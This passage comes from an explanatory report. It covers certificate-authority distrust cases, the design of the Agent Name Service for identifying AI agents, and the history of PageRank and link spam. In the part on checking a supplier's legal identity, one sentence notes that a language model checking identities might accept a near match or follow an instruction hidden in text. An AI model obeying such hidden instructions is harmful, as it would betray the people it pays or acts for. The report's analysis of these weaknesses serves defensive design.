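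Mozilla treated both companies differently. It was already due to stop trusting an old Chunghwa root for websites because of the root's age. In March 2025, Taiwan's digital ministry asked for a delay while it replaced about 12,000 certificates on government websites. Wilson (2025) proposed waiting another two or three months in *Postponement of Removal of Websites Trust Bit for ePKI Root CA*. Chong Jing reported in *Firefox agrees trust transition for Chunghwa Telecom eCAs* that Mozilla did not distrust the company as a whole. In *NETLOCK*, an incident report on Mozilla's bug tracker, kaluha.roland noted that Mozilla also still trusted a Netlock root for websites in April 2026.

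### 1.1.1.1: twelve certificates that nobody noticed

Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, runs a public service at the address 1.1.1.1 that looks up domain names for millions of devices. Devices reach the service by its numeric address, so its certificate has to include that address. Anyone who had a false certificate for 1.1.1.1 and could divert the traffic could read which sites people were looking up and send them to the wrong ones.

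Fina, a Croatian CA, issued twelve such certificates between February 2024 and August 2025 without Cloudflare's permission. It entered them in the public logs, but they drew no public attention until a post on the forum Hacker News on 1 September 2025, more than eighteen months after the first. Fina told Cloudflare that it had been testing its systems and had typed in the wrong address. The certificates named a fictional company, "TEST D.D.", and Fina had revoked five of the twelve within about half an hour, which fits that account. Three were still valid when the post appeared, the oldest of them from May.

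Cloudflare operates CT logs and a monitoring service that warns its customers about false certificates. "We failed three times," the company wrote in *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025). Its system did not raise alerts for certificates that named an IP address. Its filters were not good enough to pick out suspicious certificates among the huge number it legitimately orders. Because the alerts were noisy, it had not switched them on for all its own domains. Staff then misjudged two reports received through its vulnerability programme, and picked up the case only from a public mailing list on 3 September.

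Microsoft's root programme trusted Fina, while those of Apple, Mozilla, Chrome and Android did not. About nine hours after receiving notice, Microsoft told Cloudflare that it was blocking the certificates, and Fina revoked the last of them the next morning. Cloudflare found no evidence of an attack but could not rule one out. It called the discovery lucky, because most programs that look up domain names don't require certificates to be logged, so unlogged ones would have worked just as well.

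### eMudhra, 2026: outside the browser

On 17 October 2026, a researcher called Wayne reported a more dangerous case. The Indian CA eMudhra had generated eight of its signing keys with almost no randomness, so since April 2025 anyone had been able to calculate the private keys from the public certificates. Wayne proved this by signing a short message with all eight. With one of those keys, an attacker could impersonate any website.

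Firefox and Chrome blocked the certificates that day, Apple on the 19th and Microsoft on the 20th, according to *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026). The logs contained no certificates signed with the eight keys. Browsers that require a log entry would have rejected an unlogged forgery, so an attacker could not have used the keys against them without leaving a record in the logs.

Many programs outside the browser lack this protection. They check the CA's signature but not the logs, and many don't receive the browser makers' lists of revoked certificates either. The makers of Python packages, Node.js, Go, curl and various versions of Linux each had to release an update. Nobody knows whether attackers used the keys against such software in the preceding eighteen months. An AI agent that connects through one of these libraries instead of a browser is also less protected.

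Chrome removed one of eMudhra's two roots and asked about the other. eMudhra announced that it would leave the business, but did not satisfy Google about how it handled its keys. In early November, the Chrome Root Program gave less than two weeks' notice of a 16 November cut-off for new certificates under the remaining root (*Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store*, 2026). Firefox users reported that two Indian government websites no longer loaded, and *eMudhra* (2026), on Mozilla's Bugzilla, links both reports to the incident.

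### Who writes the rules and who enforces them

CAs and browser makers agree on common rules, the Baseline Requirements, in the CA/Browser Forum. Its March 2025 list of participants includes people from the CAs Chunghwa Telecom and eMudhra, and from Apple, Microsoft and Chrome (CA/Browser Forum, 2025). The removals came through root programmes, the processes by which makers of major browsers and operating systems each decide which CAs their software trusts. Each maker may set stricter rules than the Baseline Requirements. Chrome's policy requires a CA's value to Chrome users to exceed the risk of including it.

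Root programmes still rely on outside audits, despite DigiNotar's clean audit record, but they now combine them with the logs and with incident reports that CAs have to publish. Wilson (2026), in *Mozilla News*, counted 75 compliance incidents in his March report to the Forum. The largest group was 19 audit findings, followed by 14 failures to disclose something on time. He saw fewer mistakes by individual employees and more faults in the design of automated systems. Later in the spring, Mozilla tightened its requirements on transparency, documentation and audits (Mozilla, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2*, 2026). Mozilla also withdraws website trust from any root whose key is more than fifteen years old (*CA/Root CA Lifecycles*), so many removals in 2026 had nothing to do with the CA's conduct.

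In April 2025 the Forum also voted to cut the maximum life of a certificate from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. A false certificate that nobody finds will then expire sooner. Shorter lives also make it easier to remove a large CA. Under the 398-day limit, an Entrust certificate issued on the last day before Mozilla's cut-off could remain in use until January 2026. Under a 47-day limit, it would have expired in mid-January 2025. But site owners have to automate renewal, and a CA outage of a few weeks becomes a serious problem for the CA's customers.

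### The power of a few browser makers

A site owner needs a certificate that works in every major browser, so one large browser maker can end a CA's business with public websites even if the others disagree. Chrome's decision on Netlock had most of that effect while Mozilla still trusted the CA. But a browser's distrust protects only its own users, so people whose software trusted Fina gained nothing from Chrome and Firefox not trusting it.

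Google's position is the most delicate because it judges its own competitors: it makes Chrome and operates CT logs, but also runs a CA, Google Trust Services. Nothing in these cases suggests that it removed a CA to win customers, and Mozilla independently reached similar conclusions on Symantec and Entrust. But Google's test, "value that exceeds the risk", is loose. In the Symantec case, Google invited public comment through its process for changing web features, then skipped the final approval that process requires and called the matter a "product-level decision". Mozilla debates its decisions on a public mailing list. Google complained in 2017 that neither Microsoft nor Apple announced changes in trust beforehand.

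Governments have limited say in which authorities browsers trust. Taiwan had to ask Mozilla, an American software organisation, for more time to replace the certificates on its own public websites. Mozilla granted the extra months, but Chrome's separate cut-off for Chunghwa's new certificates still took effect that summer.

Browser makers' policing of CAs has probably been worth this concentration of power, at least for people who use browsers. Asghari and colleagues described a large CA as the safe choice because nobody would dare to remove it, but the removal of Symantec ended that assurance. Log timestamps have since let browser makers remove a CA without immediately breaking its customers' sites, which makes the threat of removal believable for smaller offences too. Browser makers' power is also easier to accept because site owners can move to other CAs and much of the evidence is public.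 However, Google's notice on Chunghwa and Netlock named no incident, so it gave outsiders less help in checking that evidence than it could have.

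## Agent Name Service: a registry built on domain names and certificates

The Agent Name Service (ANS) uses the web's domain names and certificates to identify AI agents, and it records every registration in a transparency log. GoDaddy, which sells domain names, published the first code and runs a working service. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, an internet-draft by Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (April 2026), describes the design. Anybody can submit an internet-draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops most internet standards. Drafts expire after six months unless somebody renews them, and this one expired on 15 October.

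On 10 November, ANS became a Linux Foundation project with a new specification in seven documents, ANS-0 to ANS-6. The Linux Foundation announced that the specification was "now formalized", but the project's own site, *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, describes the documents as drafts under active development.

### One registration, step by step

The draft gives the example of an imaginary company, Acme, registering version 1.5.0 of a customer support agent at support.example.com. Acme deals with a registration authority (RA), which carries out the checks and obtains the certificates.

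1. Acme's software generates a pair of keys and sends the RA a request. The request contains the domain, the version number, at least one address where the agent accepts work, and an application for an identity certificate. The private key stays with Acme.
2. The RA tests whether Acme controls the domain. It uses ACME, the protocol behind most automated website certificates, which has nothing to do with the company's name. The RA gives Acme a random value to publish, either in a file on its web server or in DNS, the system that translates domain names into internet addresses and can also hold short text records. The RA then looks for the value there.
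3. The RA obtains two certificates. A public CA issues the server certificate, which names support.example.com and works like any website's. (Acme can also bring one it already has.) A private CA issues the identity certificate, which contains the agent's full ANS name, ans://v1.5.0.support.example.com, and so belongs to one version of the software.
4. The RA signs a record of the registration and adds it to the log. The record includes the domain, the version, the fingerprints of both certificates and an identifier for the RA server that did the work. After this, nobody can edit the entry. Acme can only register a new version or revoke this one.
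5. Acme publishes DNS records that the RA has prepared. One gives the location of the Agent Card, another the address of the log entry, and a third the fingerprint of the server certificate.

A private CA has to issue the identity certificate because the Baseline Requirements don't allow public CAs to put an ans:// address in a website certificate. Browsers and operating systems don't recognise that private CA, so an agent must install the CA's root certificate before it can check identity certificates. The ANS developer kit does this for the agent.

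The draft is inconsistent about the order of the last two steps. Its registration sequence puts the log entry before the DNS records. In its list of registration states, however, the RA checks those records before the agent becomes active, and the log entry is due only on activation. In the running service, the log entry comes last, according to GoDaddy's *ANS Developer Documentation*. For domains that GoDaddy manages, the service checks control of the domain and creates the DNS records automatically.

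Acme has to register again for every change to the software, even a one-line fix. The developer kit reduces this to a single command. The old and new versions can both stay active while customers move over, and they share the server certificate because the domain hasn't changed.

### Paying a supplier $50,000

In the draft's main example, a company wants its payment agent to send $50,000 to the agent that handles a supplier's invoices. The payment agent has a web address for the other agent and must decide whether that agent belongs to the supplier. It can make up to three checks.

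The payment agent opens a connection and checks the server certificate, as a browser would. It then looks up the certificate's fingerprint in the domain's DNS records and compares the two. This second check, known as DANE, guards against a rogue CA. It depends on DNSSEC, a system of signatures that prevents outsiders from forging DNS records. The intruder who used DigiNotar to sign a certificate for Google could not have put a matching fingerprint into Google's signed DNS records.

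For the third check, the payment agent follows another DNS record to the transparency log. It verifies that the entry is in the log, compares the fingerprint there with the certificate it received, and confirms that the registration is still active. The payment agent presents its own identity certificate when it connects, so both sides can identify themselves. It doesn't receive the supplier's identity certificate, so it learns the supplier's version number from the log entry.

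The draft defines three tiers: Bronze for the first check alone, Silver for the first two and Gold for all three. The tiers describe how thoroughly a client checked, so two clients can reach different tiers with the same agent. The names can mislead, because "Gold" sounds like a rating of the agent itself.

An impostor can pass all three checks. An attacker who registers a domain resembling the supplier's controls that domain, and can therefore get a server certificate for it, publish the fingerprint and register an agent with ANS. The draft opens with this attack, and the project's design document, *Agent Name Service*, acknowledges that registration doesn't settle the $50,000 question. It says that the impostor "starts cold", without the real supplier's history, but that proof of the organisation's identity has to come from elsewhere.

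A company that already knows the supplier can defend itself by comparing the domain with the one in its supplier records. ANS makes that comparison more reliable because the right domain is hard to fake. This check doesn't work for a new supplier, because the company has no domain on record to compare.

If the supplier's agent runs on a hosting platform, at supplier-invoicing.platform.example.com, the RA's check shows only that the platform controls platform.example.com. The platform can enter the supplier's legal identifier in the registration without the supplier signing anything. The April design lets the supplier issue a signed credential that authorises the platform to act for it.

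The November specification keeps the basic procedure but makes more of it optional. Le Fil IA's *Le standard ANS fait du nom de domaine l'identité des agents IA* (2026) gives the details. It is a machine-written summary of a report by another French outlet, ActuIA, and no person reviewed it before publication, so it deserves less weight than the specification.

| Point | April 2026 draft | November 2026 specification |
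|---|---|---|
| Control of the domain | Tested through ACME | The same |
| Identity certificate | Required | Optional |
| Version numbers | New number for every change | The same number can never be used twice |
| Certificate fingerprint in DNS | Needed for Silver and Gold | Optional |
| DNSSEC | RA warns if it is missing | Not required |
| Legal entity identifier | Optional field | Postponed |
| Log check | Gold only | One of three standard checks |
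| Proof that the other agent holds its key | Both sides present certificates | The same, or a signed proof sent with each request |

The other two standard checks are that the registration is valid and unrevoked, and that the other agent holds the private key. Making the log check standard is an improvement because a client can no longer treat Bronze as sufficient. The weaker role of the identity certificate is harder to understand, because under the earlier design document an RA that skipped this certificate was only "a verified agent directory", not an ANS registration authority.

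### Valid certificates on fraudulent sites

Phishing sites, which imitate a bank or shop to collect passwords, exploited the same gap between controlling a domain and being the organisation people expect to find there. Certificates became free and automatic when Let's Encrypt opened to the public at the end of 2015. By March 2017, it had issued 15,270 certificates for domains with "paypal" in their names. Vincent Lynch of The SSL Store, a certificate reseller, checked a sample and estimated that almost 97% of the 15,270 had gone to phishing sites. The Anti-Phishing Working Group found that more than four in five phishing sites used encrypted connections by the end of 2020.

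The applicants controlled their domains, which was all the certificates were meant to show, so no CA had failed in the way DigiNotar did. Let's Encrypt argued that a CA is badly placed to judge what a site is for, and that browsers do this better with their lists of dangerous sites. That seems right, but it means that a valid certificate is almost no evidence that a site's operator is honest.

For an Extended Validation (EV) certificate, the CA also checks that the applicant is a real legal entity, and browsers used to display the entity's name in green next to the web address. In 2017, the security researcher Ian Carroll showed that this wasn't enough to identify a company. Carroll registered a company called Stripe, Inc in Kentucky and obtained an EV certificate in that name, for $177 and less than an hour's work. The payments company Stripe is incorporated in Delaware. Safari at the time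 hid the web address and displayed only the company name, so the address bar looked the same on Carroll's site as on the real one.

Most people didn't look at the name anyway. In a large experiment with Chrome users, published in 2019, Google researchers found that hiding the name made no significant difference to what people did on a site. Safari had already stopped showing it in 2018. Chrome and Firefox moved it to a panel that users have to click to open in the autumn of 2019.

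This evidence applies less to agents, because software can read a certificate field on every connection. An EV certificate also contains the company's registration number and place of registration. Hardly any shoppers would check these against an official record, but a payment agent could do it in a fraction of a second and would find that a company in Kentucky is not the one in Delaware.

However, the payment agent must already have the right number from a source other than the agent it is checking. If it has only the name "Stripe, Inc", it can be fooled as easily as a person. Ordinary code should do the comparison, because a language model might accept a near match or follow an instruction hidden in the text. A strict client would also have few partners at first, since Courtney and colleagues note that machine endpoints rarely use certificates that name the organisation.

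Software could more easily use the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a 20-character code that stays with a company whichever domains it uses. ANS had a field for the LEI in April but later postponed it, which leaves the November specification without its clearest protection against look-alike suppliers.

### Three layers and five scores

The draft leaves other services to decide whether to pay, and divides the evidence for that decision into three layers. ANS supplies the first, identity. The second, operational maturity, consists of third-party documents such as a security audit or a health-privacy certificate, which may be up to a year old. The third, behaviour, includes completed transactions, the share of payments that settled, and disputes. In the design document's example, an invoicing agent has completed 14,000 small payments in a quarter and settled 99.7% of them.

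A separate service, the Trust Index, combines the layers. The *Trust Index Open Specification* (2026), a companion to the April design, has it score each agent from 0 to 100 on five dimensions:

- integrity, which covers the technical condition of the registration and software
- identity, or how well somebody has checked who is behind the agent
- solvency, or whether the agent could pay for damage it causes
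- behaviour towards other agents and users
- safety, including tests for data leaks and harmful actions.

The scores lead to one of four recommendations: read-only use, ordinary transactions, high-stakes financial or legal delegation, or no dealings at all.

The specification discourages a single overall score because it can hide important differences between agents. In its example, a travel agent and a trading bot have similar averages, 69 and 62, but the travel agent scores 90 on identity and 15 on solvency, while the trading bot scores 55 and 85. The travel agent is suitable only for read-only use, while the trading bot can handle transactions.

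The same document works through the $50,000 payment. The supplier's agent scores 95 on identity but 12 on solvency, because its proof of funds is out of date, and the payment agent refuses to send the money. The refusal is sensible, but the example tests the wrong danger, because an agent that scores 95 on identity is presumably not the impostor from the draft's opening. The impostor would have no history and probably a low identity score, as would an honest supplier in its first month of business.

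It is also unclear how good the scores would be. The specification sets the five dimensions but not how to calculate the scores, so two providers can score the same agent differently, as credit bureaus do with borrowers. Competition between providers may improve their methods, but it may also let an agent's operator advertise whichever score is highest.

The main route to the top identity grade is an EV certificate. The specification also requires the agent to have a verified link to a legal entity or to a person's biometric data, which limits Carroll's trick. Still, any registered company can apply for an LEI, including one called Stripe, Inc in Kentucky. The link is more useful against repeat offenders. An operator with a bad record can easily register a new domain, but needs a new company to escape an LEI and, in the specification's words, "a new person" to escape a biometric record.

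Operators can raise their scores by publishing more documents, such as a detailed card describing the agent or a list of its software components, and directories then rank the agent higher. This gives honest operators a reason to do more than the minimum, but a patient fraudster can publish documents too. The evidence that is hardest to fake is in the third layer, where ANS supplies only a stable name to attach it to.

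### A new model or a new owner under the same name

A certificate can remain valid while the agent it identifies changes. In the design document's example, a supplier passes a security audit on Tuesday and updates its model on Wednesday. When transactions go wrong on Thursday, nobody can establish which version was running the day before. To prevent this, ANS requires a new version number for each change.

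But the operator chooses when to issue a new number. *Agent Name Service* states, "No mechanism binds the label to the running code." Operators should register again when they change the code, the model's weights, the prompts, the documents the agent searches, its safety settings or the tools it may use. If they don't, and the published card stays the same, neither the RA nor its monitors will detect the change.

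ANS lets a business verify which software version an agent's operator declared, and when. It can't confirm that the agent is running that version, although Jared Sine, GoDaddy's chief strategy and legal officer, wrote in *Fortune* that ANS lets a business verify "whether its software matches its registered version" (*AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting*, 2026).

The agent runs on the operator's computers, and everyone else sees only its replies. Adding a fingerprint of the model to the registration wouldn't prove which model the agent uses, because the operator could supply the fingerprint of one model and run another. Many operators rent a model that an AI company runs, and they may not know exactly when the company changes it.

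Special hardware could provide better evidence. Some processors can load a program into a protected area and sign a fingerprint of it, so a client trusts the chip's maker instead of the operator. Courtney and colleagues list this as future work. The signature would cover only what runs inside the protected area, so an agent that sends its questions to a rented model elsewhere would need a similar guarantee from the model's provider.

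For now, the Trust Index relies on incentives, some of which discourage disclosure. It treats regular releases as a sign of maintenance and hourly changes as a sign of instability, so an operator who declares every change to a prompt could look less stable than one who declares nothing. The index can lower the silent operator's score only if somebody notices that the agent has started to behave differently.

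A declared version is still useful after something goes wrong, because the design document requires agents to sign each transaction with the key of their identity certificate, which ties the transaction to that version. An operator who denies authorising a payment then has to explain the signature, and one who misstated the version has left permanent evidence of it. The identity certificate is now optional, so a customer who wants this signed record has to insist that the agent use one.

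Ownership is easier to track, at least when a domain changes hands. The RA repeats its test of domain control whenever the operator renews or registers a new version. In between, a monitor checks the domain's registration data for a new owner, though it may miss one because registrars differ in how much they disclose about owners. If someone with a different account registers an agent on a domain that already has one, the RA must revoke the old registration so that the buyer doesn't inherit the seller's reputation. Until one of these checks detects the change, the old reputation stays with the domain.

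Sine's example of a hidden change is a supplier that buys a procurement agent, keeps its software and domain name, and nudges it to recommend the supplier's own products. The checks may well catch the change if the supplier buys only the domain and the software. They probably won't if it buys the whole company that runs the agent, because the same company still controls the domain, appears in the registration data, and uses the same RA account and LEI. A customer who worries about this has to watch company ownership or examine the agent's recommendations.

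### Testing the design against the certificate failures

After a break-in like DigiNotar's, ANS would give investigators better records. Each log entry identifies the RA server that produced it, so auditors could list everything the server had registered.

The list would be complete only if false certificates had to appear in the log. In the April draft, an agent that accepts a connection checks the caller's identity certificate only against the private CA. An intruder in the RA could obtain such a certificate without logging it, and the agent would accept it. The November rule that agents check the log before they trust one another appears to close this gap. The draft's other protection is a DNS record containing the identity certificate's fingerprint. Only the agent's operator may write this record, so an intruder in the RA can't make it match a false certificate. Where GoDaddy is both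 the RA and the manager of the domain's DNS, keeping those two roles separate depends on GoDaddy's internal controls.

Certificate Transparency relies on domain owners to recognise certificates they didn't order, so logging alone did not expose Fina's certificates for 1.1.1.1. ANS can automate part of this check, because a registered agent's domain should contain DNS records that match the agent's log entry. A monitor compares the two, and the draft sets a target of detecting DNS changes within 24 hours. If somebody tricked an RA into registering an agent on Cloudflare's domain, the matching records would be missing and the monitor could report it. The monitor would not detect an agent on a look-alike domain, because the records there would match.

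Courtney and colleagues let the monitor report faults but not revoke, because a malicious monitor could otherwise shut down legitimate agents with false alarms. Before acting, the RA needs reports from several monitors, each with cryptographic evidence, and must confirm the fault itself. It then publishes a reversible notice, and directories stop listing the agent. The agent's certificates still work, so a client that already has the address may continue to deal with it. These rules are a reasonable protection against false alarms, but an attack like the one on Gmail users in Iran would do most of its harm in the meantime.

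Once an RA revokes a registration, clients should learn of it much faster than browsers learned of revoked certificates. The April draft has the private CA publish revocations within five minutes. The November specification also lets clients work offline with a short-lived signed statement of the agent's status. Le Fil IA reports that the worst-case delay is then two hours and ten minutes. Like the certificates lasting a few days that Langley proposed, these statements expire even if an attacker blocks the connection.

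Other parts of the April draft repeat the browsers' mistake. If a client can't reach the log, it falls back to the certificate and DNS checks and records the downgrade. If it can't validate the DNS signatures, it falls back to the certificate alone. An attacker who controls the connection could cause both failures and turn a Gold check into a Bronze one. A payment agent about to send $50,000 can wait, so the defense a browser maker might offer for such leniency, that users need to get past a hotel's login page, doesn't apply to it.

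The lifetime of the identity certificate is another weak point. The CA/Browser Forum's limit for website certificates, currently 200 days, doesn't apply to private CAs, and the draft sets no maximum. A sample log entry in the draft shows a lifetime of 214 days, and one in the design document shows a year. Each new version of an agent needs a new certificate, so frequent updates would shorten this in practice. But an agent that never changes could go without a new test of domain control until its certificate expires.

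The draft describes the RA and the log as the system's two "chokepoints", with identity entering through the RA and evidence leaving through the log. The log's signing key is especially sensitive, because new entries couldn't be trusted if somebody stole it. Anyone who had saved a signed root before the theft could still use it to check older entries, so Courtney and colleagues are slightly too pessimistic when they write that "every sealed record in the log becomes untrustworthy". Most clients won't have saved one, however. Many browsers require timestamps from at least two logs, so the theft of one log's key isn't enough to deceive them, but an ANS registration needs only one log.

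The draft recommends three safeguards. The signing key should be on a different machine from the log. The operator should regularly publish the log's root on an independent public ledger, where an attacker with the key can't rewrite the history. An agent should be able to register with one organisation and have another keep the log. The third safeguard matters because the draft allows a single company to handle both registration and the log, and states that its safeguards fail if the two operators collude.

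The ledger is supposed to be the main protection against a compromised operator, but the draft relied on it before it was ready. *Trust Index Open Specification*, published a month before the draft, marks checks against an independent ledger as pending. Even a finished ledger would protect only clients that compare its roots with the ones they receive.

The draft's security considerations also cover more ordinary threats. To guard against false data in the registry, the draft relies on the RA's checks and a log that nobody can alter, but that log would also preserve any false entry that passed the checks. If the RA goes down, agents with valid certificates can still connect. The developer kit generates the private keys, so a corrupted copy could steal them from every operator who installed it. To reduce this risk, the draft proposes open code, signed releases and, where possible, keeping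 keys in secure hardware.

ANS would also have to deal with careless registration authorities (RAs). The draft plans for many RAs and a shared list of their private CAs, which agents would install as browsers install roots. A caller could then present an identity certificate from any RA on the list, which brings back the weakest-link problem unless the other agent also checks the log and the domain's DNS records. The Trust Index can lower the scores of all the agents that a careless RA registered, a mild penalty that browser makers never had. For stronger measures, the draft envisages a body like the CA/Browser Forum. But browser makers, not the Forum, removed Symantec and Entrust, and they could do so because they controlled the lists in their own software. In ANS, whoever maintains the shared list would have that power.

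## PageRank and link spam

A verified name doesn't show whether an agent is any good, just as a web address doesn't show whether a page is worth reading. Google originally judged web pages by counting links as recommendations, and within a few years people were buying and selling fake ones.

### A link as a vote

In 1997, search engines mainly compared the words in a query with the words on a page. The page's author controlled those words and could add any that brought in visitors, even in text that readers couldn't see. *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, the 1998 paper in which Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page introduced Google, reports that only one of the four leading commercial search engines returned its own search page in the top ten results for its name.

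Brin and Page, then doctoral students at Stanford, borrowed an idea from academic publishing, where citations serve as a rough measure of a paper's importance. A link resembles a citation, and a page's author can't easily make other people link to it. PageRank, their score for pages, counts links but gives more weight to a link from an important page and less to a link from a page that links to many others. One link from Yahoo's home page could therefore be enough to rank a page highly. Brin and Page thought this was right, because Yahoo was unlikely to link to a bad page.

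They explained the score with an imaginary "random surfer", who starts on a random page and keeps clicking links without ever going back. Eventually the surfer gets bored and starts again on another random page. A page's PageRank is the probability of finding the surfer there. For a page A, the formula is

PR(A) = (1 − *d*)/*N* + *d* × [PR(T₁)/C(T₁) + … + PR(Tₙ)/C(Tₙ)].

*N* is the number of pages on the web, T₁ to Tₙ are the pages that link to A, and C(T₁) is the number of links on page T₁. The damping factor, *d*, is the probability that the surfer follows a link instead of jumping to a random page. Brin and Page usually set it to 0.85, so the surfer jumps 15% of the time. (Their paper prints the first term without the *N* and in one place describes *d* as the chance of getting bored. Both appear to be slips, since the scores could not add up to one as they intended without the division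 by *N*.)

Each page's score depends on the scores of other pages, so a computer starts by giving every page the same score, then repeatedly applies the formula to all of them until the scores barely change. In 1998 this took a few hours for 26 million pages on an ordinary workstation.

Suppose the web has only three pages. A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A. With *d* = 0.85, C scores 0.397, A scores 0.388 and B scores 0.215. A has one incoming link and C has two, but A scores almost as high because its link comes from C, the highest-scoring page, which links to nothing else. B also has one incoming link, but it comes from A, whose influence is split between B and C.

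The random jumps keep the surfer from getting trapped in a group of pages that link only to one another. They also give every page a minimum score of (1 − *d*)/*N*, even if nobody links to it. This minimum is tiny, but anyone who can create pages can collect it as many times as they like.

### What a link farm earns

A link farm is a group of pages that someone creates to raise the rank of a target page. In a simple example, *k* fake pages link only to the target, the target links back to all of them, and no other page links to any of these pages. The minimum score is *b* = (1 − *d*)/*N*, and the target's score is *p*.

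The target divides its influence among *k* links, so each fake page scores *b* + *dp*/*k*. Each fake page has only one link and passes everything on to the target, which therefore scores

*p* = *b* + *dk*(*b* + *dp*/*k*) = *b* + *dkb* + *d*²*p*.

Collecting the terms in *p* gives

*p* = *b*(1 + *dk*)/(1 − *d*²).

For *d* = 0.85 and *k* = 100, this is 86*b*/0.2775, or about 310*b*. The average page on the web scores 1/*N*, which is about 6.7*b*, so a hundred fake pages raise the target's score to roughly 46 times the average with no links from anyone else's pages. Without the links back to the fake pages, the target would score only 86*b*, because a surfer who reached it would leave instead of returning through the farm.

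The target's score grows in proportion to *k*, the number of fake pages, and reaches about 3,070*b* with a thousand of them. Brin and Page's link formula did not limit this growth, although in another part of their search engine, repeating a query word on a page soon stopped adding to the page's score.

*Link Spam Alliances* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, 2005) proves that no other arrangement of the same pages gives the target a higher score. It also shows that two spammers can raise their targets' scores further by cooperating. If each has a farm of a hundred pages, they can link their targets to each other and remove the targets' links to the fake pages. Each target's score then rises from 310*b* to about 573*b*. The total score of the two farms stays the same, but the fake pages, which nobody needs to find, now hold only the minimum.

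A spammer can also get links from real sites, for example by posting on an unmoderated message board. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina show that each such link is equivalent to some number of extra fake pages. If a real page scores 1,000*b* and has ten links, one of which goes to the target, that link is worth as much as a hundred more fake pages. A spammer will choose whichever method is cheaper, and under the original PageRank, fake pages cost little more than their hosting.

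### Starting from trusted sites

Brin and Page had mentioned a possible defense in passing. If the bored surfer always returned to one page or a chosen group of pages, they wrote, deliberately misleading the system could become almost impossible. Six years later, *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) developed this idea into a method for separating good sites from spam. EigenTrust, a reputation system for file-sharing networks, had used a similar idea in 2003.

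TrustRank relies on the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones. A human expert examines a small number of pages, and those that pass form a trusted seed set. Trust then spreads from those pages along links.

The paper illustrates the method with a web of four good pages and three bad ones, in which the creator of one good page has been tricked into linking to a bad one. The expert has approved two of the good pages and rejected one of the bad ones. Trusting every page within one link of the approved pages lets in three of the four good pages and no bad ones. Extending the limit to two links lets in all four good pages, but extending it to three also lets in a bad one. Trust therefore has to weaken with distance. It should also weaken when a page links to many others, since somebody who links to hundreds of pages has probably checked each of them less carefully.

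TrustRank changes only one part of the PageRank formula. In PageRank, every page receives a minimum score of (1 − *d*)/*N*. TrustRank instead divides the total of these minimum scores, 1 − *d*, among the seed pages, and all other pages can gain score only through links.

The link farm's hundred pages now start with zero, and adding a thousand more would still give the target zero. If the farm obtains a link from a page with some trust, and that link carries an amount λ, the target scores *d*λ/(1 − *d*²). This score doesn't depend on *k*, the number of fake pages, so one fake page that sends the surfer back to the target is as useful as a hundred.

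Gyöngyi and colleagues tested TrustRank on 31 million sites indexed by the search engine AltaVista. They used fewer than 200 seeds and examined over 2,000 sites by hand. They concluded that this small seed set was enough to filter out spam from a significant part of the web. The sites with the highest trust scores included almost no spam, whereas ordinary PageRank had ranked some spam sites near the top.

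A low trust score is weaker evidence of spam than a high score is of honesty. An honest site that no trusted site links to yet scores zero, just like a link farm. Gyöngyi and colleagues suggested using the scores to choose which sites a person should inspect or to correct the ordinary ranking. Both uses are safer than excluding every site that scores zero.

The results also depend heavily on the choice of seeds. A computer can suggest sites whose links lead to large parts of the web, but a person has to approve them, and that person's idea of a reputable site affects the ranking of millions of others. If the seeds are mostly American universities and government agencies, a good site about Bolivian law would probably receive little trust, because few links lead there from the seeds. Adding Bolivian seeds would help, but somebody would then have to judge which Bolivian sites are reputable.

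Under TrustRank, fake pages are useless to spammers without a link from a trusted site, so spammers try to get one. The TrustRank paper describes two ways to trick people into giving one. A spammer can post links on an unmoderated message board, or set up a "honey pot", which offers something useful, such as copies of technical manuals, but contains hidden links to spam. Spammers also bought links, broke into other people's sites to insert them, and took over sites that already had them.

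### From Google bombs to rented reputations

Google's early ranking had another weakness in how it used link text. It attached this text to the page the link pointed to, on the theory that other people often describe a page better than its author does. This also let Google return pages it had never visited. In 2001 a blogger, Adam Mathes, asked other bloggers to link to a friend's site with the words "talentless hack", and the site rose to the top of Google's results for that phrase. In late 2003, bloggers used the same trick, by then called a Google bomb, to make George W. Bush's official biography the first result for "miserable failure".

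The links came from real, separate people, many with ordinary sites of their own, rather than from a link farm, so a search engine that counted only links from independent people would still have been misled. A seed set of trusted sites would not have helped much either, because the White House site deserved its trust. The links were false only in how they described the page. Google was reluctant to correct individual results by hand, and it did not announce a software fix until January 2007. The fix stopped most of these pranks.

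J. C. Penney, an American department store chain, benefited from a commercial link-spam campaign. For several months up to early 2011, it ranked at or near the top of Google's results for general searches such as "dresses", "bedding" and "area rugs", and above Samsonite for "Samsonite carry on luggage". The *New York Times* asked a search specialist to find out why, and he found about 2,000 pages linking to the chain's site, many on sites about unrelated subjects such as snoring or diamond drills. J. C. Penney denied authorising the links and dismissed its search consultants.

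Google had caught J. C. Penney breaking its rules three times before, but this time it acted only after the newspaper got in touch. Its staff then demoted the site by hand, and within about two hours the store fell from first place to 71st for the Samsonite search. This was much faster than certificate revocation, because Google controls the ranking itself and doesn't have to wait for millions of browsers to receive the change. Detection was slower. Like the false certificates for 1.1.1.1, the links were public the whole time, but only somebody who suspected a problem would have looked for them.

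In April 2012, Google released Penguin, a software change that lowered the rank of sites with suspicious patterns of links. It affected about 3% of searches in English. Penguin made buying links risky, since a site could now rank lower than if it had bought none. But a site's owner doesn't control who links to it, so a competitor could in principle harm the site by buying bad links to it. Many owners also had to deal with bad links left by consultants they had hired years before. In October 2012, Google gave owners a tool for listing links they wanted it to ignore.

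After four years of complaints, Google changed Penguin in 2016 so that it mostly ignored bad links instead of penalising the sites they pointed to. This removed much of the danger to innocent sites, but also much of the deterrent, because a spammer whose links are detected loses only the money spent on them and can try again. Any system that accepts reports from strangers faces the same choice between ignoring bad reports and penalising those they describe.

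As fake links became less useful, spammers took over reputations that other people had built honestly. Google announced rules against two versions of this in March 2024. The first, expired domain abuse, means buying a domain that its owner has given up and using the links that still point to it. Google's examples include casino content on the former site of a primary school, where the people who made the links were genuinely recommending the school. The Agent Name Service's rule against inheriting a seller's reputation targets the same problem.

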